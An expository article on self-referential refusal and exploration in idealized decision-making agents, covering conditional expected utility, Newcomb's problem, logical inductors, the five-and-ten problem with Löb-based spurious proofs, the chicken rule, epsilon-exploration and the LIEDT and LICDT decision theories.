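# Self-referential refusal and exploration in agents that predict their own responses

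## Agents that hold probabilities about their own actions

Self-referential refusal occurs when an agent turns down an offer because it expects to accept it. In one case from decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, an honest and very accurate forecaster sends the agent a letter asking for money. Going by everything it has learned, the agent is nearly certain that it will pay. But it also follows a rule, the probabilistic chicken rule (p-chicken), that makes it act against any prediction about itself that it is too sure of, so it refuses. Refusing is the better choice in this case, since the payment buys nothing, but the agent's reason for refusing has nothing to do with whether paying is a good idea. In a closely related case, the same reason makes the agent lose a large prize.

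### Credence and conditional expected utility

A credence is the probability that an agent assigns to a statement. The statement is usually about something like the weather or a coin, but it can also be about the agent itself, such as "I will pay". Much of decision theory does not use statements about the agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it acts on, illustrates the usual picture with a man playing a video game. He can hold the whole game in his head, he acts on it only through the controller, and he never has to think about himself. An agent inside its environment does have to think about itself, because its action is one of the facts about that environment, and a good model of the environment will bear on that fact.

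Credences in one's own actions enter the choice through conditional probability. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and either wins or loses. It has credence 0.4 that it will go left, and credence 0.3 that it will go left and win. Its credence that it wins, given that it goes left, is the ratio of the two, 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. The conditional expected utility of an action *a* weights the utility U of each possible outcome *o* by a ratio of this kind:

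EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*), where P(*o* | *a*) = P(*o* and *a*) / P(*a*)

If winning is worth 1 and losing 0, going left has a conditional expected utility of 0.75.

Suppose the agent becomes certain that it will go right. Then P(left) and P(left and win) are both 0, so the ratio P(left and win)/P(left) is 0/0, which is undefined. An agent that knows what it will do therefore cannot use this formula to evaluate the alternative. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that this is normal in a deterministic world, because a sufficiently accurate description of such a world gives probability zero to every action the agent will not take.

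One could stipulate a value for the conditional credence when the action has probability 0. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) sets it to 1 for convenience in its proofs. That does no harm in a proof, but an agent that used this value to choose would conclude that going left is certain to win and also certain to lose. Giving the action a tiny positive probability makes the ratio defined but does little to constrain its value. If P(left) is 0.001, the credence in "left and win" can be anywhere from 0 to 0.001, so the credence in winning given left can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

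### Evidential and causal decision theory

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to take the action with the highest conditional expected utility, as just defined, so it treats the action as evidence about the world. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the action causes. In the standard formalization, which Soares and Fallenstein describe, the agent's action is one node in a graph of causes and effects. To evaluate an action, CDT cuts the links into that node from its causes, sets the node to that action, and works out what follows downstream. After the cut, the action carries no information about what led to it.

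The two theories imply different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a predictor (a party that forecasts the agent's action and acts on the forecast) puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects one-boxing and leaves the box empty if it expects two-boxing.

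Say the predictor is right with probability *r*, whichever way the agent chooses. EDT then compares

- one-boxing: *r* · $1,000,000
- two-boxing: (1 − *r*) · $1,000,000 + $1,000

At *r* = 0.9, the expected value is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. With a perfect predictor, the values are $1,000,000 and $1,000. One-boxing has the higher expected value whenever *r* exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance. CDT instead treats the contents of the box as fixed, because nothing the agent does now can change them. If the agent's credence that the million is there is *p*, one-boxing is worth *p* · $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so two-boxing is better for every value of *p*.

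Two-boxers say that whatever the opaque box holds, taking both boxes yields a thousand dollars more. One-boxers reply that people who reason this way get a thousand dollars while the others get a million. They disagree about what to hold fixed when asking what would happen if the agent acted differently. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic agents, in which mutual cooperation gives each of them 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other gets 0. If the other agent cooperates with a fixed probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting 2*p* + 1, so an agent following CDT defects. But the two agents run the same program, so their actions must match, and it is logically impossible for one agent's action to change while the other's stays fixed.

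They count it against CDT that it recommends defecting against one's own copy, though they report that CDT is the academic standard and that many decision theorists think such defection is rational. EDT has problems too. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing as EY in *Termite Dilemma*, an evidential agent gives in to the demand for money because paying is evidence against a misfortune it cannot affect. Readers don't need to settle these disputes to follow the refusal cases. Agents built on either theory can fall into them, because the chicken rule responds to the agent's credence about its own actions before the agent compares its options.

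### How a deterministic program can be unsure of its own output

The agents are computer programs. A deterministic program always does the same thing given the same input, but it can still be uncertain about its own next move and give it a credence of, say, 0.4. Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty about what a known program will print. In the first, we don't know the input, for example because it depends on a coin toss we haven't seen. In the second, we know both the program and the input but haven't worked out the result, for example whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. Observation can resolve the first kind, but only more thinking or computing can resolve the second, which is called logical uncertainty.

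A program's uncertainty about itself is mostly of the second sort. Garrabrant (2020) notes in *What Would I Do?* that the output of a deterministic algorithm is a logical sentence, so anything that assigns probabilities to logical sentences can assign one to "this program outputs *left*", and the program can consult that probability while it runs. The program can't, in general, find the answer by first running a full copy of itself, because the copy would have to run another copy before it could decide, and so on without end.

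Ordinary probability theory cannot represent the uncertainty that comes from not having finished a calculation. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A provable statement follows from any statement, including "1 + 1 = 2", so a perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure of every provable statement of arithmetic, including the value of each digit of π, as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

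A logical inductor is a computable process that assigns probabilities to logical statements and revises them each day as it computes for longer. Garrabrant and colleagues define it using a market. Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. On day *n* the process posts a price for each share, and that price is its credence in the statement. If its credence in "the program outputs *left*" is 0.4, anybody may buy or sell that share for 40 cents that day. Meanwhile, a slow, mechanical procedure keeps proving theorems, which settles more and more of the shares.

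A trader in this market is a strategy for buying and selling. Its orders each day depend on the prices so far, and its strategy for day *n* must be computable in time polynomial in *n*. On each day, the trader's holdings have a value under every assignment of true and false to the statements that is consistent with what the procedure has proved by then. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above, so that it makes unbounded gains at bounded risk. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader exploits.

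Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof arrives on day *t*, the trader has at most 50 cents times *t* at stake. From then on, each share it buys is worth a dollar, so its profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit. This market is therefore not a logical inductor. The same argument applies to any pattern that a fast program can detect, so a logical inductor's prices have to reflect such patterns, often long before the proofs arrive.

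A trader's orders must also vary continuously with the prices, which matters a good deal for statements about oneself. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought it at any price under 50 cents and sold it at any price from 50 cents up would leave the market with no price at which trade could balance. If the trader's orders change continuously, there is a price between those at which it buys and those at which it sells where it does neither. Garrabrant and colleagues use this to prove that a computable logical inductor exists. They combine the traders into one and, each day, find prices at which the combined trader has essentially nothing to gain.

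One weakness of the guarantees is that they hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. An algorithm whose prices are all badly wrong on the 23rd day can still be a logical inductor. The theory therefore supports claims only about what an agent of this kind eventually does.

Two of the long-run guarantees matter most in the refusal cases. One is calibration on repeated patterns. Suppose a fast program can write down a series of statements, such as "the agent pays in round *n*" for each *n*. Among the statements to which the inductor gives a credence of about 80 percent, the share that are true approaches about 80 percent, provided that share converges. It does not always converge. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a series in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, in which the statements in each block are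 all true or all false, depending on one hard-to-compute digit of π. The right credence in each statement is one half, but the running share of true statements never settles, and the theorem guarantees only that it keeps returning to near one half. They get a stronger result when a fast program can find out whether the earlier statements were true before the inductor has to assign a credence to the next one. The average gap between credence and truth then shrinks to zero.

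The other guarantee is that the inductor approximately knows its own credences. If its credence in the *n*th statement lies between two bounds by at least a small margin, the inductor is nearly certain that the credence lies between them. If the credence lies outside the bounds by at least a small margin, the inductor is nearly certain of that. Margin and error both shrink towards zero as *n* grows. An agent whose credence in paying is 0.97 will thus become nearly certain that this credence is above 0.9. The theorem does not cover credences right on a bound, and it cannot, because some sentences refer to their own credences.

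In Garrabrant's simplest example, a program goes left if its credence that it will go left is below one half, and otherwise goes right. Any firm expectation would make itself false, so the credence approaches one half and the program can use its own choice like a coin flip. It can still go left very many times in a row, since the share of lefts is guaranteed only to return repeatedly to values arbitrarily close to one half.

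### Repeated rounds and the predictor

The refusal cases take place in an endless sequence of similar rounds because the guarantees apply only in the long run. In each round, the predictor makes its forecast and arranges what the agent will see, either a letter or no letter, or a full box or an empty one. The agent observes this, consults its current credences, acts, and receives that round's payoff, which is all it tries to maximise in that round. It then adds the observation to the established facts it uses to set its credences in the next round. This requires no special machinery, because Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a further statement gives a logical inductor for the enlarged set of facts. The calibration results therefore cover credences such as "I will pay, given that the letter has come", as long as the letter keeps coming.

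The predictor may be perfect or fallible. Soares and Fallenstein stress that a fallible predictor is enough to create Newcomb-like problems. They give the example of programmers who know their agent well enough to predict with 90 percent accuracy whether it will cooperate with them.

However, an agent's choice against a fallible predictor can depend on whether the predictor knows more about the agent than the agent knows about itself, and not only on the predictor's success rate. Suppose the predictor has access only to the agent's own logical inductor. In Newcomb's problem, it looks up the agent's credence *c* that it will one-box, and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box with probability *c*. The agent also knows *c*, at least approximately, so it expects *c* · $1,000,000 conditional on one-boxing and *c* · $1,000,000 + $1,000 conditional on two-boxing. Its action gives it no further evidence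 about the opaque box once it knows *c*, so even an evidential agent takes both boxes. The same agent would learn to one-box against a predictor that foresees the action itself.

Because the agent is a program, a perfect predictor can also run it on an input that the agent never actually receives, and so find out how it *would* answer a letter before deciding whether to send one. The predictor in the refusal cases works this way. It selects what the agent experiences by forecasting the agent's responses, and the agent learns what it tends to do from that selected experience.

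## Why an agent needs to take actions it expects not to take

An agent that learns from repeated rounds sees only the results of the actions it takes. Suppose it can go left for $5 or right for $10, but believes that going right pays nothing. It goes left every round and collects the $5 it expected, so its experience never corrects its false belief about going right. This is the exploration problem. Exploration means taking an action that the agent does not currently judge best in order to learn its consequences.

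An agent that plans ahead will often explore of its own accord. Say it expects 100 rounds and has credence 0.1 that going right pays $10 rather than nothing. Trying right once costs it $4 on average. A good result would earn it an extra $5 in each of the other 99 rounds, which is worth $49.50 in expectation, so it tries. If its credence is 1 in 10,000, the expected gain is about 5 cents and the cost is nearly $5, so it never tries. *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a paper on how agents revise their causal models, notes that a standard agent values exploring according to its current beliefs and never considers that those beliefs might be incomplete, even if surprises have forced it to abandon earlier ones. The agents in the refusal cases lack even this motive to explore, because each maximises only the payoff of the current round.

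### A valid proof for the wrong choice

The standard example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. *Embedded Agency* gives a version in which the agent has the complete source code of a very small universe, including its own, and the universe pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes the $5 it gets *x*, and if it takes the $10 it gets *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. If the search is long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the $5, although one would expect it to find none.

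The reason is Löb's theorem, a result about what a formal system, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic, can prove about its own proofs. For any statement P, if the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. This is surprising, as an article in Inference explains, because "if P is provable, then P is true" holds for every P if the axioms are sound, meaning that they prove only true statements. But the system can prove this conditional only for those P that it can prove anyway.

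The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L, built to be equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" and "L is provable" are both provable, so P is provable as well. By the theorem's assumption, P is then true. This shows that if L is provable, then P, which is equivalent to L. So L is provable, and P follows. The system can carry out this argument itself, given a few basic facts about provability that *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of a logic textbook, sets out. One is that whenever the system proves a statement, it can also prove that the statement is provable.

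In the five-and-ten problem, let P be "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". The argument goes as follows.

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent's search then turns up this proof, or another in which *x* is greater than *y*, and the agent takes the $5.
3. The universe pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10. In logic, an "if … then" statement whose first part is false counts as true, whatever the second part is. So the second half of P is true too.
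5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The formal system can prove this, because it can reason about the source code of both programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

This reasoning contains no mistake for the agent to discover, so thinking for longer won't help. The agent takes the $5 because it can prove that the $10 would be worth nothing, and that statement is true only because it takes the $5. *Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof, and calls the more general problem a spurious counterfactual, which is a false belief about what an action would lead to that persists because the agent never takes the action.

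*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a forum post, objects that an agent of this kind isn't trying to maximise utility, and that its designer has merely hard-coded it to look for one arbitrary statement. The objection has some merit. *Embedded Agency* admits to having "slightly cheated", since the agent takes the $10 by default and only a proof in favour of the $5 can change that. An agent that looked for any proof about the two payoffs, shortest first, and took whichever bill the proof favoured would get the $10, because the legitimate proof is very short in such a simple universe.

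But the honest proof isn't always the shortest. Vladimir Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012, posted as cousin_it) considers a universe that runs a long and complicated computation before it pays out the $10. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which chooses a whole pattern of responses in advance, though in these examples there is only one response to choose.) The honest proof has to follow the computation, so it gets longer, while the spurious proof doesn't depend on that branch of the program and stays about the same length. An agent that tries short proofs first could therefore end up with the $5 by accident. In Slepnev's main example, a separate program searches for proofs and accepts only the spurious one. The agent checks the proof it receives, correctly finds it valid, and takes the $5.

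For an agent without the built-in default, the weak point in the argument is step 2, which goes from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds this proof before any other". Benson-Tilsen (2014) points out in *UDT with Known Search Order* that the agent can take this step only if it knows a good deal about its search order. If it could always take this step, it could prove in the same way that it takes the $10, and the system would be inconsistent.

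Another suggestion is that no real agent can be certain of its own action, since its hardware might fail. *Embedded Agency* replies that a little uncertainty makes the counterfactuals well defined but not reasonable. Suppose an agent is confident that it will go left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It would then expect going right to come with the other bad consequences of damaged circuits. It could always go left for this reason, regardless of what lies to the right.

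### A trader whose bets never come due

An agent that uses a logical inductor can fail to learn that the $10 is better, even though a logical inductor does not have to wait for a proof. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, considers an agent that faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly. In each round, the agent takes the bill with the higher expected utility conditional on taking it, as estimated by the logical inductor's market. Garrabrant constructs a logical inductor for which this agent settles permanently on the $5.

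In his construction, one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It spends this money on conditional contracts, which are bets about what happens if the agent takes the $10. If the agent doesn't take the $10, the contract is void and the trader gets its stake back.

The trader can build such a contract from ordinary shares. Suppose it wants the credence that the agent gets $10, given that the agent takes the $10 bill, to stay at 0.01. The trader sells one share in "the agent takes the $10 and gets $10" and buys a hundredth of a share in "the agent takes the $10". At a conditional credence of 0.01, the sale pays for the purchase. If the agent takes the $5, neither share pays out and the trader breaks even. If the agent takes the $10 and gets it, the trader owes $1 and receives 1 cent, for a loss of 99 cents.

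The market price implies that taking the $10 is worth 10 cents in expectation, so the agent takes the $5. The contracts on taking the $10 are then void, so the trader keeps all its money and does the same thing in the next round. Its bets about what happens if the agent takes the $5 are accurate, so it loses nothing on those either.

Other traders may correctly believe that the $10 bill pays $10, and they can take the other side of the contracts. But their contracts are void too, so they never earn the money they would need to move the price. The definition of a logical inductor rules out only markets that some trader can exploit, and no trader can profit from this error. Garrabrant and colleagues had listed reasonable answers about contradictory states of affairs among the things one should want from a good reasoner. Here the market's answer about an action the agent never takes is unreasonable,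 but the market still satisfies their definition.

Garrabrant shows that at least one logical inductor behaves this way, not that all of them do. In the comments under his post, William_S asked whether the rich trader is representative of the underlying difficulty. Sam Eisenstat answered that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so one often has to use something like worst-case analysis instead. He expected the problems found this way to correspond to real ones in very capable agents, but called this a difficult question.

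### The chicken rule as a threat

For agents that search for proofs, there is a remedy that costs nothing in practice. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, gives the agent an imaginary device that can tell it whether any given statement has a proof, so that it needs no time limit on its search. The agent then works in three steps:

1. If the system proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action.
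2. Otherwise, find for each action a payoff that the system proves would follow from it.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found.

The first step is the chicken rule, which Slepnev calls playing chicken with the universe. He credits the basic idea to Vladimir Nesov and himself. In the comments, Nesov recalls his earlier wording, "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity".

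This rule blocks the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. The system can prove from the universe's source code that if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10. Suppose it could also prove that if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0. The agent can't get both amounts, so the system could prove that the agent does not take the $10. But then the first step would make the agent take the $10, and the system would have proved something false, which a sound system cannot do. So a sound system cannot prove that the agent gets $0 if it takes the $10. The agent finds only the true payoffs and takes the $10.

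The agent takes the $10 here because of the third step. The first step, the chicken rule, never triggers, because the agent would act on it only if the system proved a falsehood. The rule therefore works only as a threat. (Slepnev first wrote that the system would have to be inconsistent, and changed this to unsound after a reader's correction. If the agent finds its proofs by an ordinary finite search, which the system can retrace step by step, consistency is enough to keep the rule from triggering.) But the system cannot prove its own soundness, so it cannot prove that the agent won't act on the rule, which causes a different problem in Troll Bridge.

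Benson-Tilsen argues that some threat of this kind may be unavoidable. He studies agents that go through the possible payoffs of each action in a fixed order and keep the first one they can prove. If an agent could prove that it doesn't take an action, it could prove any payoff for that action, so it would keep whichever came first. He shows that the only ordering that guarantees the best available result in every such problem puts the highest conceivable payoff first for every action. An action that the agent provably avoids would then look as good as possible, so the agent would take it, which is another form of the chicken rule.

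He doesn't much like this conclusion. The agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge on purpose, and it isn't clear whether it would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own code. He also warns that the rule doesn't carry over easily to agents that work with probabilities. The obvious version is to take any action that has probability 0, but in at least one framework this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal.

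### Exploration as a deed

The rich trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10, so a threat that the agent never carries out has no effect on the trader. In a comment on Garrabrant's post, William_S proposed changing the agent's beliefs before each decision by adding traders with enough money to keep the credence in every action at or above a small positive number ε. He hoped the rich trader would then lose its wealth. Eisenstat replied that the contracts would still be void whenever the agent did not take the $10, whatever probability the market gave to the agent taking it.

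Under ε-exploration, the agent takes each available action with at least a small frequency ε, whatever it thinks of that action. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the rich trader renews one contract in every round. About once in a hundred rounds, the agent takes the $10 and gets $10, and the trader loses 99 cents. With $1,000, the trader lasts about 100,000 rounds, or fewer if it has to raise its bets to hold the price against rivals who have started to win. When its money runs out, the conditional credence moves towards the truth, and the agent begins to take the $10 because it now expects more from that action.

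In Garrabrant's version of ε-exploration, the agent takes any action that it expects to take with probability below ε. He presents this rule as the counterpart of the proof-based chicken rule, and it is the same as p-chicken, though he does not use that name. With this addition, his agent does learn to prefer the $10. The share of rounds in which it takes the $5 keeps returning to about ε or less, but does not go to zero because the agent must also explore the $5.

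The exploration also has to be unpredictable to the agent itself. If the agent explored in every hundredth round and knew this, a rich trader could bet only on the other ninety-nine, in which the agent never takes the $10, and the trader's contracts would always be void again. The agent would learn that the $10 is worth taking in exploration rounds, but nothing about the other rounds. *Embedded Agency* similarly argues that an agent that can tell when it isn't about to explore may treat exploration as a separate case and fail to apply what it learns there to other cases. It recommends a rule like p-chicken, under which the agent cannot remain confident that it won't explore.

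An agent that uses ε-exploration sometimes takes actions it thinks are bad. Garrabrant notes that this could be disastrous for an agent that makes many different decisions, because some of the actions it tries may be ruinous. A proof-based agent with a sound proof system can threaten to take the worst available action without ever taking it, but a learning agent can only find out whether an action is harmful by taking it. A later paper, *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld and Demski, 2023), makes this kind of testing a requirement of rationality. Roughly, an agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow the ones that deliver the rewards they predict.

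### Whether the rule is needed at all

Slepnev, again as cousin_it, objected in a comment on Garrabrant's post that an agent doesn't need the chicken rule in a setting with modal logic or a halting oracle. He suggested that the first obstacle might therefore come from the logical inductor and not from the ideal that it approximates. The modal logic here is provability logic, which has a symbol for "it is provable that". He had described an agent of this kind in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*. The forum dates that post to 2017, but its comments go back to about 2014.

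His 2011 agent looks for one provable payoff per action. The modal agent collects every provable statement that links an action to an outcome, and takes the action linked to the best outcome. It has no separate chicken step, but if it could prove that it would not take the $10, it could also prove that taking the $10 leads to the best possible outcome, so it would take the $10. Abram Demski remarks in the comments that this is implicitly a sort of chicken rule. Benja Fallenstein adds there that the agent may still prove some false statements about an action it doesn't take, but only when it already gets the best possible outcome, so they do no harm. The objection is right that nobody has to write the rule in as a separate step, but the agent would still take an action if it proved that it wouldn't.

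In the same discussion, Demski gives a reason why an agent using evidential decision theory would still benefit from an explicit rule. Without one, the agent could prove which action it will take, and would then divide by zero when it conditioned on the others.

Replying to Slepnev under Garrabrant's post, Eisenstat conceded that an agent using a logical inductor can solve the five-and-ten problem itself. If the inductor respects the basic rules of propositional logic and gives probability 1 to whatever it has already proved, it can use the proofs about each bill, and the agent takes the $10. Eisenstat meant the example only as an illustration. Garrabrant's project is about decisions in which the agent cannot prove what its actions lead to, at least not with its computing power, and must generalise from what happened before. Eisenstat thought this was a different kind of problem from the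 one provability logic solves and would need new ideas. An agent in that position has no proof to correct a false belief about an action, and it can correct the belief from past rounds only if it has sometimes taken the action.

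## The probabilistic chicken rule and the ceiling on self-prediction

An agent has to explore unpredictably, or traders will bet only on the rounds in which it doesn't explore. A deterministic program can't flip a coin to decide when to explore, but it has credences about its own actions, so it can get much the same effect by predicting what it will do and then doing something else. Garrabrant's self-predicting programs start from this trick and build up to p-chicken.

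### Acting against one's own forecast

Write Pₙ(left) for the inductor's credence, in round *n*, that the program will go left in that round. The simplest program, mentioned earlier, goes left if Pₙ(left) is below one half and otherwise goes right. The second program does the same with any threshold *p* between 0 and 1:

- If Pₙ(left) < *p*, go left.
- Otherwise, go right.

The credence in going left has to converge to *p*. Garrabrant proves such claims by supposing that the credence doesn't converge to the claimed value, then asking how a trader could make money from that.

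Let *p* be 0.8, and suppose the credence falls to 0.7 or lower infinitely often. The program goes left each time, because 0.7 is below 0.8. A trader that buys a share in "left" each time pays at most 70 cents and receives $1. If it waits for each share to pay out before buying the next, it never has more than 70 cents at stake, and its winnings grow by at least 30 cents a time without limit. Now suppose the credence rises to 0.9 or higher infinitely often. The program goes right each time, so a trader that sells a share in "left" collects at least 90 cents and never has to pay anything back. No trader can exploit a logical inductor, so neither case can happen. The same argument works for any other pair of values on either side of 0.8, such as 0.79 and 0.81, so the credence converges to 0.8.

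Strictly speaking, these traders aren't allowed, because a trader's orders must vary continuously with the price, and theirs jump from nothing to a whole share. In their proof, Garrabrant and colleagues use orders that are zero at the threshold and grow as the price moves away from it, reaching full size at a distance of 1/*n* in round *n*. The range of prices that produces a partial order therefore shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

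The program has no such restriction. It compares the exact price with *p*, while the traders see the price slightly blurred. Once the price is close enough to 0.8, the program can determine which side of the threshold the price is on, but the traders can't. The unpredictability comes from this difference. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the price as settling so near 80 cents that, under any efficient inspection, it looks 80 percent likely to be below the threshold and 20 percent likely to be above. If "below" looked more than 80 percent likely, traders would buy and push the price up. If "above" looked more than 20 percent likely, they would sell.

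They compare this with a person whose friend owns a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely it is that, at 10am tomorrow, the person's credence in this very claim will be below 80 percent. The claim becomes false if the person grows confident in it and true if the person comes to doubt it. As 10am approaches, the person's credence gets so close to 80 percent that the person can't guess whether the scanner will show it above or below that number.

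The second program thus behaves like a biased coin. Its own inductor can't do better than forecasting left with a probability of about 80 percent, even on any subset of rounds that a fast program can pick out, such as the even-numbered ones.

As with the simplest program, though, the actions don't have to look like coin flips. The program might go left in every round from the thousandth to the millionth. Lefts would then make up at least 99.9 percent of its actions so far, and a later stretch of rights would have to bring that share back down.

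Runs this long are possible when the results come in late. If a fast program can look up each action before the next round starts, the stronger calibration result mentioned earlier applies, and the share of lefts converges to *p*. Runs can still keep getting longer, but their length as a fraction of the rounds played so far must approach zero.

The trick hides the action from the program's own inductor and from fast traders. But anyone with enough computing power to work out the exact price for round *n* can check which side of *p* it falls on, and so knows the action for certain.

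### Adding a choice

Garrabrant's third program tries to win a game. It goes left if it gives winning a higher credence conditional on left than conditional on right. In his example, left always wins and right wins half the time, so the program ought to go left. But it may get stuck on the right for ever, much as Garrabrant's other agent got stuck on the $5. The fourth program adds exploration:

1. If Pₙ(left) < ε, go left.
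2. If Pₙ(right) < ε, go right.
3. Otherwise, go whichever way gives the higher conditional credence of winning.

The first two steps repeat the threshold trick, with a small threshold for each action. They make the program go left often enough to learn that left wins. From then on it goes left with probability 1 − ε, and goes right only when it has assigned too high a probability to going left.

The fifth program, which interested Garrabrant most, keeps the exploration steps but chooses differently. It asks which way it probably went, given that it won, and copies that distribution. Suppose its credence in left is *x*. Left always wins, and right wins half the time, so

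P(left | win) = *x* / (*x* + (1 − *x*)/2) = 2*x* / (1 + *x*)

Starting from one half, this gives 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9. These values rise more gradually than in the fourth program, which jumps straight to the better action. Because 2*x*/(1 + *x*) is greater than *x* for every *x* strictly between 0 and 1, *x* keeps rising until the exploration steps stop it at 1 − ε, the same value as before.

### The floor and the ceiling

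The probabilistic chicken rule is the exploration part of the fourth program, stated for any finite set of actions. In each round, after making its observation, the agent consults its credence in each action and then acts as follows:

1. If its credence in some action is below ε, it takes that action (the least expected one, if there are several).
2. Otherwise, it takes the action it judges best.

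*musings on exploration*, a polemical essay on this family of decision theories, contrasts this explicit first step with the implicit exploration of agents that search for proofs. The inductor takes the step when its expectation is strong enough, without needing a proof.

Under the rule, the credence in any action can fall below ε only by an amount that vanishes in the long run. If the credence in some action fell below ε by a fixed margin infinitely often, the agent would take that action each time, and a trader could buy shares in it for less than ε dollars and receive a dollar for each. The agent explores in exactly the rounds when the credence in some action is below ε.

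With two actions, a floor on the credence in one puts a ceiling on the credence in the other. The agent takes exactly one of the two, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that when exactly one of a set of statements is true, the sum of an inductor's credences in them converges to 1. If the sum were 1.03 infinitely often, a trader could sell one share in each statement for a total of $1.03 and pay out exactly $1. If it were 0.97, the trader could buy one share in each for $0.97 and collect $1. So if neither credence can stay below ε, neither can stay above 1 − ε. With three actions, the other two credences each have a floor of ε, so the ceiling is 1 − 2ε.

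The rule applies to the agent's credence when it acts, after it has added its observation to the established facts. This matters when some observations are rare. If ε is 0.01 and the bills arrive on a red tray once in a thousand rounds and on a blue tray otherwise, the agent has to explore in about one in a hundred of the red rounds, which is about once in 100,000 rounds overall. If it tried to meet its quota by exploring only in the blue rounds, its inductor would learn the pattern and assign one action a probability near 1 whenever the tray was red, which would trigger the rule.

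For a worked example, take an agent with ε = 0.01 that faces the five-and-ten problem repeatedly and has learned what each bill pays. It prefers the $10. What it does depends on how sure it is of doing so:

| Credence that it takes the $10 | Credence that it takes the $5 | What it does | How a trader profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | takes the $10 | buys "takes the $10" at 90 cents, gains 10 cents |
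| 0.98 | 0.02 | takes the $10 | buys "takes the $10" at 98 cents, gains 2 cents |
| 0.995 | 0.005 | takes the $5 | sells "takes the $10" at 99.5 cents, keeps it all |

Traders push the credence up when it is below 0.99 and down when it is above. At 0.99, a share costs 99 cents. If the agent takes the $10 in 99 rounds out of 100, a trader that buys a share every round gains 1 cent in each of those 99 rounds and loses 99 cents in the remaining one, so it breaks even.

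### LIEDT and LICDT

An agent can also explore by means of a sentence that is not about its actions at all. For each round, let Sₙ be a sentence built so that

Sₙ is true if and only if Pₙ(Sₙ) < ε

The sentence Sₙ refers to its own probability, much as the sentence L in the proof of Löb's theorem refers to its own provability. It behaves like the second of Garrabrant's programs, with ε as the threshold. The inductor's credence in Sₙ therefore converges to ε, and Sₙ is true in about a fraction ε of the rounds, with no pattern that a fast program can exploit. Whenever Sₙ is true, the agent explores by taking the action it least expects to take given that it is exploring.

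This spreads the exploration over all the actions. With ε = 0.01 and two actions, the agent explores each one in about half a percent of the rounds. One of the two is the action it would have taken anyway, so its credence in the better action settles near 0.995 rather than 0.99.

The trigger for exploration is also different. An agent that already divides its choices evenly between two actions never triggers p-chicken, because it is never sure enough which one it will take. It still explores, however, when Sₙ is true.

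LIEDT and LICDT are two decision theories built on a logical inductor with an exploration step. The names stand for logical-inductor versions of evidential and causal decision theory. Let Aₙ be the agent's action in round *n* and Uₙ its utility. Outside exploration rounds,

- LIEDT takes the action *a* with the highest Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = *a*)
- LICDT takes the action *a* with the highest Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = *a* and the agent is exploring)

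Here Eₙ is the inductor's expectation, which needs its own definition because the utility may be a number that the inductor hasn't finished computing. For a quantity between 0 and 1, Garrabrant and colleagues average the inductor's credences that it exceeds 0, 1/*n*, 2/*n* and so on up to (*n* − 1)/*n*. In round 4, an inductor with credences 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 that the quantity exceeds 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 has an expectation of 0.625. Multiplying each possible value by its credence and adding the results can give an expectation outside the possible range, because the credences in early rounds may not yet reflect that the quantity has only one value. A conditional expectation averages conditional credences instead, and these are well defined because exploration keeps each action's probability above zero.

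LIEDT treats everything correlated with an action as a reason for or against it. LICDT is meant to leave out whatever usually leads the agent to choose that action. It relies on the rounds in which exploration picked the action, because it has no causal diagram to cut. Medical trials similarly assign treatments at random to separate a drug's effect from the reasons people take it.

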